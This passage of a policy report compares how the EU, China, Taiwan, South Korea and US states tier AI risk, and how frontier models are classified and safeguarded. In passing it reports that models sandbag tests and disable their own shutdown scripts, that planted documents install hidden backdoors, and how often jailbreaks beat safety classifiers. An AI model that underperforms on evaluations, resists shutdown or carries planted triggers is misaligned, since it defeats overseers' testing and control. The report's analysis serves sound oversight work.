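| Is it a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside check? | Article 6(1) | High-risk |
| Is its purpose on the list? | Article 6(2), Annex III | High-risk, unless the exception applies |
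| Does it meet the terms of the exception without profiling anyone? | Article 6(3) | Not high-risk, but the provider must document why |
| Does it interact with people, generate content, recognise emotions or categorise people biometrically? | Article 50 | Transparency duties, in addition to any others |

The pyramid does little harm as a first explanation, but it can mislead a company that uses it to work out its duties. A firm that sells an interview chatbot might classify it as "high-risk", look no further, and miss that applicants also have to be told they are talking to a machine.

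### Grading by several factors in China

A Chinese organisation that follows the framework first grades risk by the scenario, the level of intelligence and the scale of use, though TC260's Chinese wording in version 3.0 allows other factors. It then matches its countermeasures to the grade, which in version 2.0 ranged from low to extremely serious.

Each factor covers a source of risk that the others do not. A program that recommends songs and one that recommends doses of medicine may be equally capable and popular, but they operate in very different scenarios. An agent that can place orders without asking is more dangerous than one that drafts them for approval. A flaw that would annoy fifty users can disrupt a city if everyone there relies on the same service.

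Combining the factors into one grade is harder. A simple program with a hundred million users and a highly autonomous one confined to a single laboratory might or might not both deserve a middling grade. Sheehan and Singer call the system in version 2.0 high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and note that sector regulators are meant to adapt it. Until they do, two careful assessors could easily grade the same product differently.

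A draft national standard, which TC260 opened for comment on 15 July 2026, is more specific. According to China Briefing, a publication of the consultancy Dezan Shira & Associates, it covers risks to computer systems, information and the physical world, as well as cognitive and ethical risks. It describes an application by its scenario, its intelligence and, in place of scale, its task, such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously. The assessor then considers how likely each risk is and how severe its effects would be.

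A system's overall grade is the highest grade it receives for any one risk. If a delivery robot poses a low risk to information but a major risk of running people over, its grade is major. Averaging the two would understate the danger to people. However, under this rule one pessimistic estimate can raise the grade of a whole product.

Neither document attaches binding duties to a grade. China Briefing expects the standard to be recommended, not mandatory, but adds that regulators often use such standards to judge whether a company has complied with binding laws. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng suggests that companies that voluntarily follow version 3.0 will earn more consumer trust.

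### Taiwan's procedure and South Korea's category

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs has written instructions for regulators in its *人工智慧風險分類框架* (AI risk classification framework), dated 7 July 2026. The framework is based on the AI Basic Act and covers only civilian uses. The ministry expects the regulator responsible for each industry to follow four steps and then write rules for that industry.

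The regulator first lists how the industry uses or plans to use AI, who builds the systems, and whom they affect. It then checks each use against a table of twenty types of risk. Eight concern technical flaws, six concern operation and people's interactions with AI, and six concern society and the environment. Each use has its own form, so a health regulator would assess diagnostic software and appointment booking separately.

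In the third step, the regulator asks whether the use could seriously harm national security, fundamental rights, life, property, social order or the natural environment. The possibility of serious harm to any one of these is enough to make it a high-risk application. The regulator must ignore existing laws and safeguards until the fourth step, when it asks whether they cover the danger fully, partly or hardly at all, and chooses new measures to fill the gaps.

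This order matters because safeguards can make a dangerous activity look harmless. Commercial flying is very safe only because of inspections, training and backup systems, and a regulator who called it "low-risk" might feel free to remove them. Under Article 6(3) of the EU's Act, however, a safeguard can help determine the tier, since a provider may argue that its system has little influence on a decision because a human reviews the case.

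The Taiwanese form also has a box for "hard to judge yet". A regulator who ticks it must monitor the use, collect data and feedback from those affected, and assess it again in the next inventory. The AI Act gives providers no such option. But Taiwan's method demands a lot from regulators who may never have examined an AI system, and the term "serious harm" leaves them wide discretion. The ministry supplies examples of harm for each type of risk, which should help, though it says they can't replace a judgement of the individual case. It also wants regulators to consider what people would lose if an industry did without AI.

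South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, uses a single category, "high-impact" AI. It covers systems that could significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights in listed areas such as health care, energy, hiring and loans. As in the EU, the company first checks whether its own system is in the category. If it is unsure, it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm.

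### One hiring tool, two employers

Take a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. A furniture maker with thirty employees buys it to fill two posts a year. Later, a national recruitment platform adopts the same tool for thousands of employers.

Under the AI Act, the furniture maker's use of AI to rank job applications isn't banned, though an added feature that read candidates' emotions from video interviews could well be. The tool isn't a safety component of a regulated product, but it is on the Annex III list because it evaluates job candidates. The exception doesn't apply, since estimating from personal data how well someone would do a job is profiling. The tool is therefore high-risk, and would be even if the owner also read every application. Article 50 adds no duties unless the tool also talks to applicants or generates content.

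The tests give the same answers for the platform because none of them depends on the number of applicants, so both uses fall into the high-risk tier. The details of the requirements can still differ, because the Act takes account of a system's intended purpose and concrete risks when applying them. The platform's duties may also change if it offers the tool under its own name and so becomes a provider.

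Under the Chinese framework, the two uses could receive different grades because they differ in scale. The scenario is sensitive in both cases, because a job affects someone's livelihood, and the software is equally intelligent. An assessor might reasonably give the furniture maker a moderate grade and place the platform one or two levels higher. The draft standard could lead to the same gap without listing scale as a separate factor, since a mistake that affects more people has more severe effects.

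To illustrate the disagreement with invented numbers, suppose the tool wrongly buries one in every 200 qualified applicants. It would bury about one every three years at the furniture maker, which has sixty qualified applicants a year, and 10,000 a year at a platform with two million. Yet each qualified applicant faces the same 0.5 per cent chance of unfair treatment in either case. Gasiola and colleagues stress that a probability means little until someone has said which event it refers to. Here the event could be harm to a given applicant or harm to at least one applicant during the year.

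The European tier fits the applicant's point of view, since a woman whom the software unfairly rejects loses the job however small the firm is. The Chinese grade fits that of an official who has to decide where to look first. It also reflects the additional harm of a bad ranking on the platform, which may follow a person from one employer to the next, whereas someone misjudged by the furniture maker's software can apply elsewhere.

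Neither result is wrong, but each is incomplete. Under the AI Act, the Commission considers scale when it revises the list, but scale plays no part in the tests for a particular product. A regulator with few inspectors would therefore need another reason to visit the platform before the furniture maker. If systems were graded by scale, however, thousands of small employers could each receive a modest grade while using the same faulty tool. In that case, it would be better to count everyone the tool affects, whoever bought it.

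The Taiwanese method would probably reach the same answer as the European one, but by different steps. The Ministry of Digital Affairs lists systematic unequal treatment in recruitment as an example of serious harm to fundamental rights. A regulator would then check how far existing employment law deals with it.

### Can practitioners classify their own systems?

This process works only if the people who build and sell AI can apply the tests. To study how they do so, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, turned the AI Act's rules into a web tool that led users through questions much like those in the table above. Two legal experts checked the tool. Users could open explanations of legal terms, decisions on example systems, links to the Act's articles and contact details for an expert. The tool could place the same system in both the high-risk and limited-risk categories.

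The researchers tried the tool with 78 employees of a global company with more than 100,000 staff. In the first round, eleven people classified a real AI project of their own while sharing their screens with at least two observers. The projects included a program that highlights risky clauses in contracts, a robot that takes apart electric car batteries and a system that runs a building's heating and ventilation. The observers grouped their observations into statements and sent these to all the participants, who rated how far they agreed. In the second round, 67 people used the tool alone after a short tutorial, then filled in a questionnaire. The software logged how long they spent on each question and which help they opened.

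The participants had trouble mainly with legal definitions and with working out what the Act covers. One participant's heating controller, for example, might or might not count as AI, depending on whether it infers its responses or follows fixed rules. Another participant's project estimated voltages in local power grids. To decide whether that system is a safety component of critical infrastructure, an engineer must work out what happens when an estimate is wrong and know that this matters legally. Clear explanations and practical examples improved the process significantly.

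Schnitzer and colleagues studied what people need to classify a system well, so their study doesn't give an error rate for classification under the Act. An earlier experiment by Hanif and colleagues focused on accuracy and gave early evidence that people without legal training could use a decision tree, but it tested a draft of the law. The newer study took place inside one company before the 2026 amendment, and its larger round used volunteers. A small business with no legal department might do worse, though it might also have simpler products.

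Some difficulties come from the law itself, so more explanation can't remove them. Schnitzer and colleagues cite research that found uses of biometric identification that nobody could clearly assign to one category. They also contrast the Act with the EU's medical device rules, which have detailed criteria and a long history of decided cases. This uncertainty may shrink as regulators and courts deal with disputes, but the high-risk duties do not apply yet.

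### Should providers decide?

Deliberate misclassification is a bigger worry than honest confusion. A provider that concludes its product is high-risk has to pay for testing, documentation and monitoring, and it saves most of that money if it concludes otherwise. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose a way of measuring risk, or adjust the features being measured, so that a system is placed in a lower tier than it should be.

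A company can also aim for a lower tier legitimately. China Briefing advises companies to learn how the Chinese draft grades systems and to plan product design, extent of use and human oversight around a target tier. If a firm gets a lower grade because it removed a feature that rejects applicants automatically, the rules have worked as intended. Keeping the feature but renaming it "applicant flow support" would be risk hacking. A regulator who sees only the final classification can't tell which happened, so the written reasons matter as much as the result.

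The case for letting providers decide is mostly practical. They know what their software does, and they can classify it while they are still designing it. If officials had to approve each classification first, a shop's chatbot might wait months while they reviewed more complex products such as surgical robots. Providers can also err on the side of caution, and Gasiola points out that a wrong classification may burden a company with rules it didn't need to follow. For most products, such as exam-scoring software, the classification is fairly obvious anyway.

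The argument is weaker where the provider has to judge how serious a risk is. An outsider can check whether a tool profiles people, but a company asked whether its tool poses a significant risk may be tempted to give the answer it prefers. Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating risk in the Act's impact assessment or in the Commission's guidelines. They argue that the Act implies looking at severity first, so that a grave harm to someone's rights isn't dismissed because it is rare. If each company could pick its own method, some would no doubt multiply severity by a very small probability and conclude that the risk is low.

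Under the AI Act, authorities can re-examine a system that its provider has declared not high-risk, and they can fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. This check works only if authorities find the doubtful cases. A public register of exemptions, with reasons, would let competitors, journalists and rejected applicants point out some of them. In South Korea, companies can ask a ministry, which could help a cautious company, but one that hopes to avoid scrutiny is unlikely to ask.

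Taiwan's approach removes the conflict of interest from the first decision, because a company has no say over whether its industry's use counts as high-risk. The company would still have to state honestly which use its product is for, and it would depend on a regulator who may have assessed that use before the product existed. It would probably be better for providers to classify systems by plain facts, such as purpose and profiling, and for regulators to decide what counts as a significant risk. The EU already has providers classify systems by such facts, but Article 6(3) also leaves them much of the decision about significant risk.

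## How are the most capable AI models tiered?

Regulators can't assign a general-purpose model to a tier by its purpose, because one customer may build a hiring tool on it while another asks it how to break into a water company's network. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to Britain's House of Commons, treats this versatility as what sets the most advanced AI apart from conventional tools.

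Legislators tier the most capable AI models by the computation used to train them, their performance in tests, and their makers' revenue. They do this because classifying each product that customers build on a model, which works for a hiring tool, puts the duty on the wrong company when the hazard lies in the model itself. A firm that sells a recruitment chatbot can't remove the underlying model's knowledge of pathogens and may not know it is there. And if thieves copy the model's weights, there is no product to classify.

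### Counting operations

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model presumably has high-impact capabilities, and so carries systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Each operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

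The parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training text. For every token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The computer then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, and this takes about twice as much work, or four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text therefore needs

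6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is just above the line. With 16 trillion tokens it would need 9.6 × 10²⁴ and fall just below, although users might not notice any difference between the two models. The rule also needs care with models that use only some of their parameters for each token, because only the active ones count. A model with a trillion parameters that activates 50 billion at a time would need just 6 × 10²⁴ operations for the same text.

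This measure is attractive mainly because a developer can calculate it before training begins. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as the quality of its training data and the number of business users, and it can change the threshold without a new statute.

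### What the count misses

As training methods improve, developers need less computation to reach the same ability. Suppose the amount halves every year. A model that took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 could be matched in 2027 with 5 × 10²⁴, half the threshold, and the new model would not be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Meanwhile, the leading companies use ever larger computers, so models well behind the best ones also cross the threshold. Because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, a fixed threshold increasingly misses models that meet the definition and includes models that don't.

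The count also leaves out computation at run time, when a model works on a user's question. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so the model in the example uses 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it reasons for a million tokens first, it uses about a thousand times as many and may solve a much harder problem, but its training total stays at 1.2 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The acceleration came in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good outputs. The Act's total includes reinforcement learning, but not the long run-time reasoning that often results from it.

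A developer can stay below the compute threshold by stopping training slightly early, or by training a small model on a large one's answers, which passes on much of the ability for far less computation. Hiding a very large training run is harder, since it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. The threshold is therefore a decent way to find the companies that regulators should question, but a poor measure of how dangerous their models are.

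### The duties above the threshold

All providers of general-purpose models must document them. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- test the model by standard methods, including attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack

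The article doesn't say how capable a model must be before it needs stronger protection. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills much of this gap. Signing is voluntary, and a provider that declines, as Meta did, has to show compliance another way.

The Code's safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer must define its own tiers in terms of what the model can do, though it may add other measures, such as how the model tends to behave. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached.

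In cyber offence, for example, a developer might set its first tier at a model that helps a beginner adapt known malicious software, and its second at one that breaks into a well-defended network unaided. If its current model is in the first tier, the company has to explain how its tests would show that a model had reached the second, what safeguards it would then need and when it expects to get there. The company therefore has to plan for the more dangerous model before it exists.

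Two companies can draw the second tier in different places and both describe their tiers as measurable. For example, one may count any break-in, while the other counts only attacks that would shut down a power grid. The AI Office can challenge a weak definition but has no official scale to compare it with. METR doesn't believe that its template for such a framework reduces risks to acceptable levels.

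### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, combines a compute threshold with company size. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This threshold is ten times the European one. The fullest duties apply to developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million the year before. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which broadly means a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

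*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains the reasoning behind the law. Developers hold much of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and lets public bodies check their claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later rules, at a time when legislators could do harm by acting too early or too late.

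New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York), as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
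| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations | The same |
| Revenue threshold for the fullest duties | More than $500 million a year | The same |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

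Of the differences, the shorter deadline probably matters most in practice. A company that discovers on Monday that an agent has broken into someone else's computers must tell New York by Thursday, but could take two weeks to tell California unless lives are in immediate danger.

A revenue threshold is easy to check and spares small firms the cost of a compliance department, but a firm's revenue has little to do with how dangerous its models are. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no customers could train one of the world's most powerful models without having to publish a framework. In California it would still have to issue a shorter report on the model and disclose serious incidents.

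Illinois has passed a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Publication gives the companies' promises legal weight but doesn't make them demanding, since a company that sets a very high threshold for catastrophic capability can still follow its framework to the letter.

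### How companies set their own levels

Developers began writing safety policies for frontier AI before any law required them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, compares those of twelve companies. The policies all use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk unless its developer added new safeguards. The usual safeguards are tighter security for the model's weights and limits on what the released model will do and for whom.

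Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, starts by identifying such levels, which Google calls critical capability levels. In version 3.0, from September 2025, one level was the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Google runs early-warning tests meant to show when a model is approaching a level. If a model reaches a level, Google decides how strongly to guard its weights and reviews the case that releasing it would be safe.

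OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has separate risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These are the four risks in the EU's Code, so European rules seem to have shaped how an American company organises its safety work. Version 2 of OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, shows what the levels can look like. A model counted as "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat, and as "Critical" if it could, for example, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. High capability called for safeguards before release, and Critical capability called for them during development as well, because a model that dangerous could do harm if stolen from the laboratory.

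Capability levels reflect danger better than the number of operations used to train a model. A model that can design a pathogen reaches the level whatever its size. But the company that sets the level stands to lose money if its model reaches it. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival released a High-capability model without comparable safeguards.

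### Can anyone tell which level a model has reached?

The most capable models are nearing the upper limit of what existing tests can measure. METR estimates how long a task, timed by how long a skilled person would need, a model can complete about half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the result for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, as "at least" 16 hours, near the top of what METR could measure without new tasks. If a company had set its threshold at 40 hours, that result couldn't have shown whether the model was above or below it. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

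A low score is also hard to interpret, because the testers may have written poor prompts, withheld a useful tool or stopped the model after ten minutes when an attacker would let it run for a week. The Chinese framework notes that some models recognise a test and perform worse on purpose. Unlike a count of training computation, capability tests can account for computation used at run time, but only if testers give the model as much time and money as a determined user would.

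When companies are unsure whether a model has reached a threshold, they have sometimes treated it as if it had. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that it was. This approach is sensible, but it works only as long as companies are willing to apply safeguards that may prove unnecessary.

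### A public hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), an unsigned American proposal, would move responsibility for setting hazard levels from companies to federal agencies. The US standards agency NIST would set common levels together with the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies, and each level would have its own required safeguards. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners working inside the companies would check the safeguards while developers were still building the models.

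The proposal borrows from two existing scales, neither of which lets a laboratory decide for itself that its material is harmless. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities by how far the harm from an accident could reach, which depends largely on how much radioactive material they hold. Biosafety levels run from 1, for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, to 4, for agents such as the Ebola virus, which researchers handle in sealed suits or cabinets.

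A common scale would make companies comparable. According to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, without a common scale, regulators can't set requirements, examiners have nothing to enforce, and courts are less certain about liability. It would also remove the temptation for companies to set a threshold just above their newest model.

The comparison with nuclear material is weaker on measurement. An inspector can weigh plutonium, and it will be as dangerous next month as it is today, but a model can become more dangerous after inspection if someone gives it a better tool or more computing time. The proposal gives the agencies six months to decide how many levels to use and which tests separate them, which is a short time for a question that specialist evaluators are still struggling with. The scale might have to start with rough descriptions and a rule that a model goes into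 the higher level when testers can't agree.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In the same month, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers instead compare their models by how well they predict text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities a model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and lower values of both mean better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options.

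OpenAI measures a model's loss on its own computer code, which it keeps out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at around 0.76. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree not to cross a first limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements", until they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in a follow-up essay that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September. The Rupture Brief notes that they name no outside body to verify a limit.

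One advantage of perplexity is that it has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Another is that it can reveal a change of pace early. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken nearly three years at the old rate but takes about five months at the new one.

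Comparing companies is harder than comparing one company's models over time. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic cuts text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two equally good models predict the same page with a total loss of 800. A model that splits the page into 1,000 tokens scores 0.80, while one that splits it into 1,250 scores 0.64 and seems to have crossed a limit that the first is far from reaching. Each company also tests on its own code. Both problems look solvable, for example by dividing the loss by characters instead of tokens and having a third party keep a shared set of test documents.

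On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed the proposal and published the company's own loss curve, but raised deeper objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan argued that a limit based on loss has three drawbacks, the first of which is that it misses what reinforcement learning adds. The table combines OpenAI's loss figures with Anthropic's scores for overall capability, as reported by Lorica, The Rupture Brief and the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026).

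| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tries to measure how much progress such a limit would allow. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (plausible range 35% to 75%). If closed models follow the same pattern, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress.

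Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a very capable model built never to use the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would appear extremely weak. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but might struggle to tell whether an unusual training objective was a trick or good engineering.

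The third drawback is that a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous approach. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues add that researchers would keep discovering better methods while the cap was in place. Someone could steal those methods, or a company that broke the agreement could use them all at once and catch up quickly.

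They still favour the cap if a reasonable third party administers it, because it would gain time and others could build on it. That seems right if the alternative is no limit, and it is closer to Kaplan's position than the dispute suggests. Kaplan would track loss alongside the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and the extent to which AI speeds up AI research. A company would find it harder to manipulate all four measures than one, but three of them again depend on uncertain tests. Any of them would also require outsiders who can see inside the companies, and The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan's post, unlike the two OpenAI essays, raises the idea of embedding evaluators in the laboratories.

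## Which technical countermeasures are called for, and how well do they work?

Version 1.0 of the framework from the Chinese committee TC260 ends with a table that matches each of its 26 hazards to the technical countermeasures meant to reduce it. According to Sheehan and Singer, this pairing was still the core of version 2.0. The EU's AI Act instead lists properties that every high-risk system must have, whatever its particular hazards. Neither the framework nor the Act contains figures on how well any measure works, so the evidence has to come from experiments and accidents.

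### Three rows of the Chinese table

In data poisoning, an attacker plants false or manipulated material in the data a model learns from. The table lists five measures for developers against this hazard. The one that addresses it directly is to use accurate and varied data from legitimate sources and promptly filter out anything wrong or biased. The other four concern copyright, weapons-related data, sensitive data, and the rules on exports and cross-border data flows. They may be good ideas, but they would do little to stop someone from planting false medical advice on a website that developers are free to copy.

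The table lists two measures for AI that helps people make weapons. Providers should limit a service to what its users need and remove features open to abuse, and they should be able to trace how customers use their systems. This row omits the most obvious measure, which is to keep sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of training. TC260 does tell developers to do this, but the table lists it as a measure against poisoned and leaked data, so a company working through the table row by row could overlook it.

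The only countermeasure matched to loss of human control is that AI in government departments, critical infrastructure and areas that affect public safety or health should have efficient emergency controls. An electricity company could comply by ensuring its engineers can disconnect an AI controller and run the grid by hand. The measure doesn't obviously cover a model that breaks out of a test at a software company. Emergency controls also only limit the damage after people have lost control, and don't make that loss less likely.

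Version 2.0 went further, as Sheehan and Singer describe it, by calling for humans to keep the final say at critical stages and for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" to be available in extreme situations. A circuit breaker cuts a system off automatically when some measurement passes a limit, for example when a purchasing agent places a hundred orders in a minute. One-click control lets a person cut the system off by hand. Both work only if the model has no access to the switch, and version 3.0's account of models that disabled their own shutdown scripts suggests that designers can't assume this.

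On open-weight models, version 2.0 called for better assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation models and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer call this "unsatisfying", which seems right, since an assessment can find a flaw but doesn't repair the copies that people have already downloaded. TC260 acknowledges in version 3.0 that users may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards.

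### What Articles 10 to 15 of the AI Act require

The AI Act sets out its technical requirements for high-risk systems in six articles. The table compares each with the nearest recommendation in version 1.0 of the Chinese framework.

| Article | What the provider must do | Nearest recommendation from TC260 |
|---|---|---|
| 10: data | Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors; examine them for bias and gaps | Use varied data from legitimate sources; filter out errors and bias |
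| 11: technical documentation | Write it before sale, in enough detail for authorities to judge compliance, and keep it up to date | Write detailed test reports |
| 12: record-keeping | Build the system so that it logs events automatically throughout its life | Trace how customers use the system |
| 13: transparency | Give deployers instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and how to interpret its output | Disclose capacities, uses and risks |
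| 14: human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Have emergency controls in key sectors |
| 15: accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each, and protect the system against errors, poisoned data and manipulated inputs | Follow secure development standards; prevent tampering |

Article 10 matters most for the hiring software trained on a company's mostly male recruits, because ten years of those hiring decisions don't represent the people who will apply. Article 13 would oblige the provider to tell employers how accurate the rankings are, and Article 12 would require a record that anyone investigating a complaint could use. Logs and documents don't prevent a bad ranking, but without them it might go unnoticed.

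The EU AI Act's technical requirements are seldom specific. It requires "appropriate" accuracy without setting a number, and the harmonised standards that should explain the term are mostly unfinished. One of the few exact rules covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. In general, nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions in areas such as policing.

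The Act addresses a model's knowledge of weapons and its ability to escape control through the separate duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, not through these six articles.

### Filtering training data

To keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, developers usually run a quick check on the training documents, such as a search for technical terms, and send the ones it flags to a more accurate classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. They then leave the documents that the classifier rejects out of training.

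The best public test of filtering training data is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering out text related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

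That matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can switch off a filter that was applied before release. Filtering addresses open-weight risks better than the approach in version 2.0's section on them. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool, so filtering does little about the retrieval risk that TC260 added in 2025. The models were also small by 2026 standards, and a much more capable one might work out some of what the filter removed.

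Filtering is less promising against poisoning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, mixed planted documents into the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents were enough to install a hidden flaw at every size, although the largest models had learned from more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. If an attacker needs a fixed number of documents, rather than a fixed share of the data as many people had assumed, a filter that catches 99 per cent of planted documents still fails against an attacker who plants 25,000, because 250 get through. The flaw in this experiment only made the models produce gibberish, and it isn't clear that more harmful behaviour is as easy to plant.

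Filters also fail through human error. According to *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026), an account of Anthropic's risk reporting, misconfigured rules let unwanted data into training across several generations of models. Teams had conflicting assumptions about who was responsible for each part of the process, and staff discovered the problem only while investigating odd behaviour in a new model.

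### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A provider can screen requests and answers instead of removing knowledge from the model. An input classifier scores how dangerous each request is, and an output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it, so the provider can stop it partway. The provider has to choose the score at which to intervene. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate questions, such as those from biology students.

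Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested such a pair at Anthropic (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). They trained the classifiers on examples that a language model had written from a list of permitted and forbidden content. Of 10,000 artificial attacks, 86 per cent succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4 per cent against the protected one. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points, but running the model took 23.7 per cent more computation. When Anthropic invited the public to attack the system for a week in February 2025, four of the 339 participants got through all eight stages.

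By December 2026, outsiders could compare companies' safeguards. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI for safety and security, measures how often a single attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons gets past a model's safeguards. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them. The rates for chemical and biological weapons respectively were 1.4 and 2.9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3 and 3.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7 and 6.2 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

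A rate per attempt can sound safer than it is. If every attempt had an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

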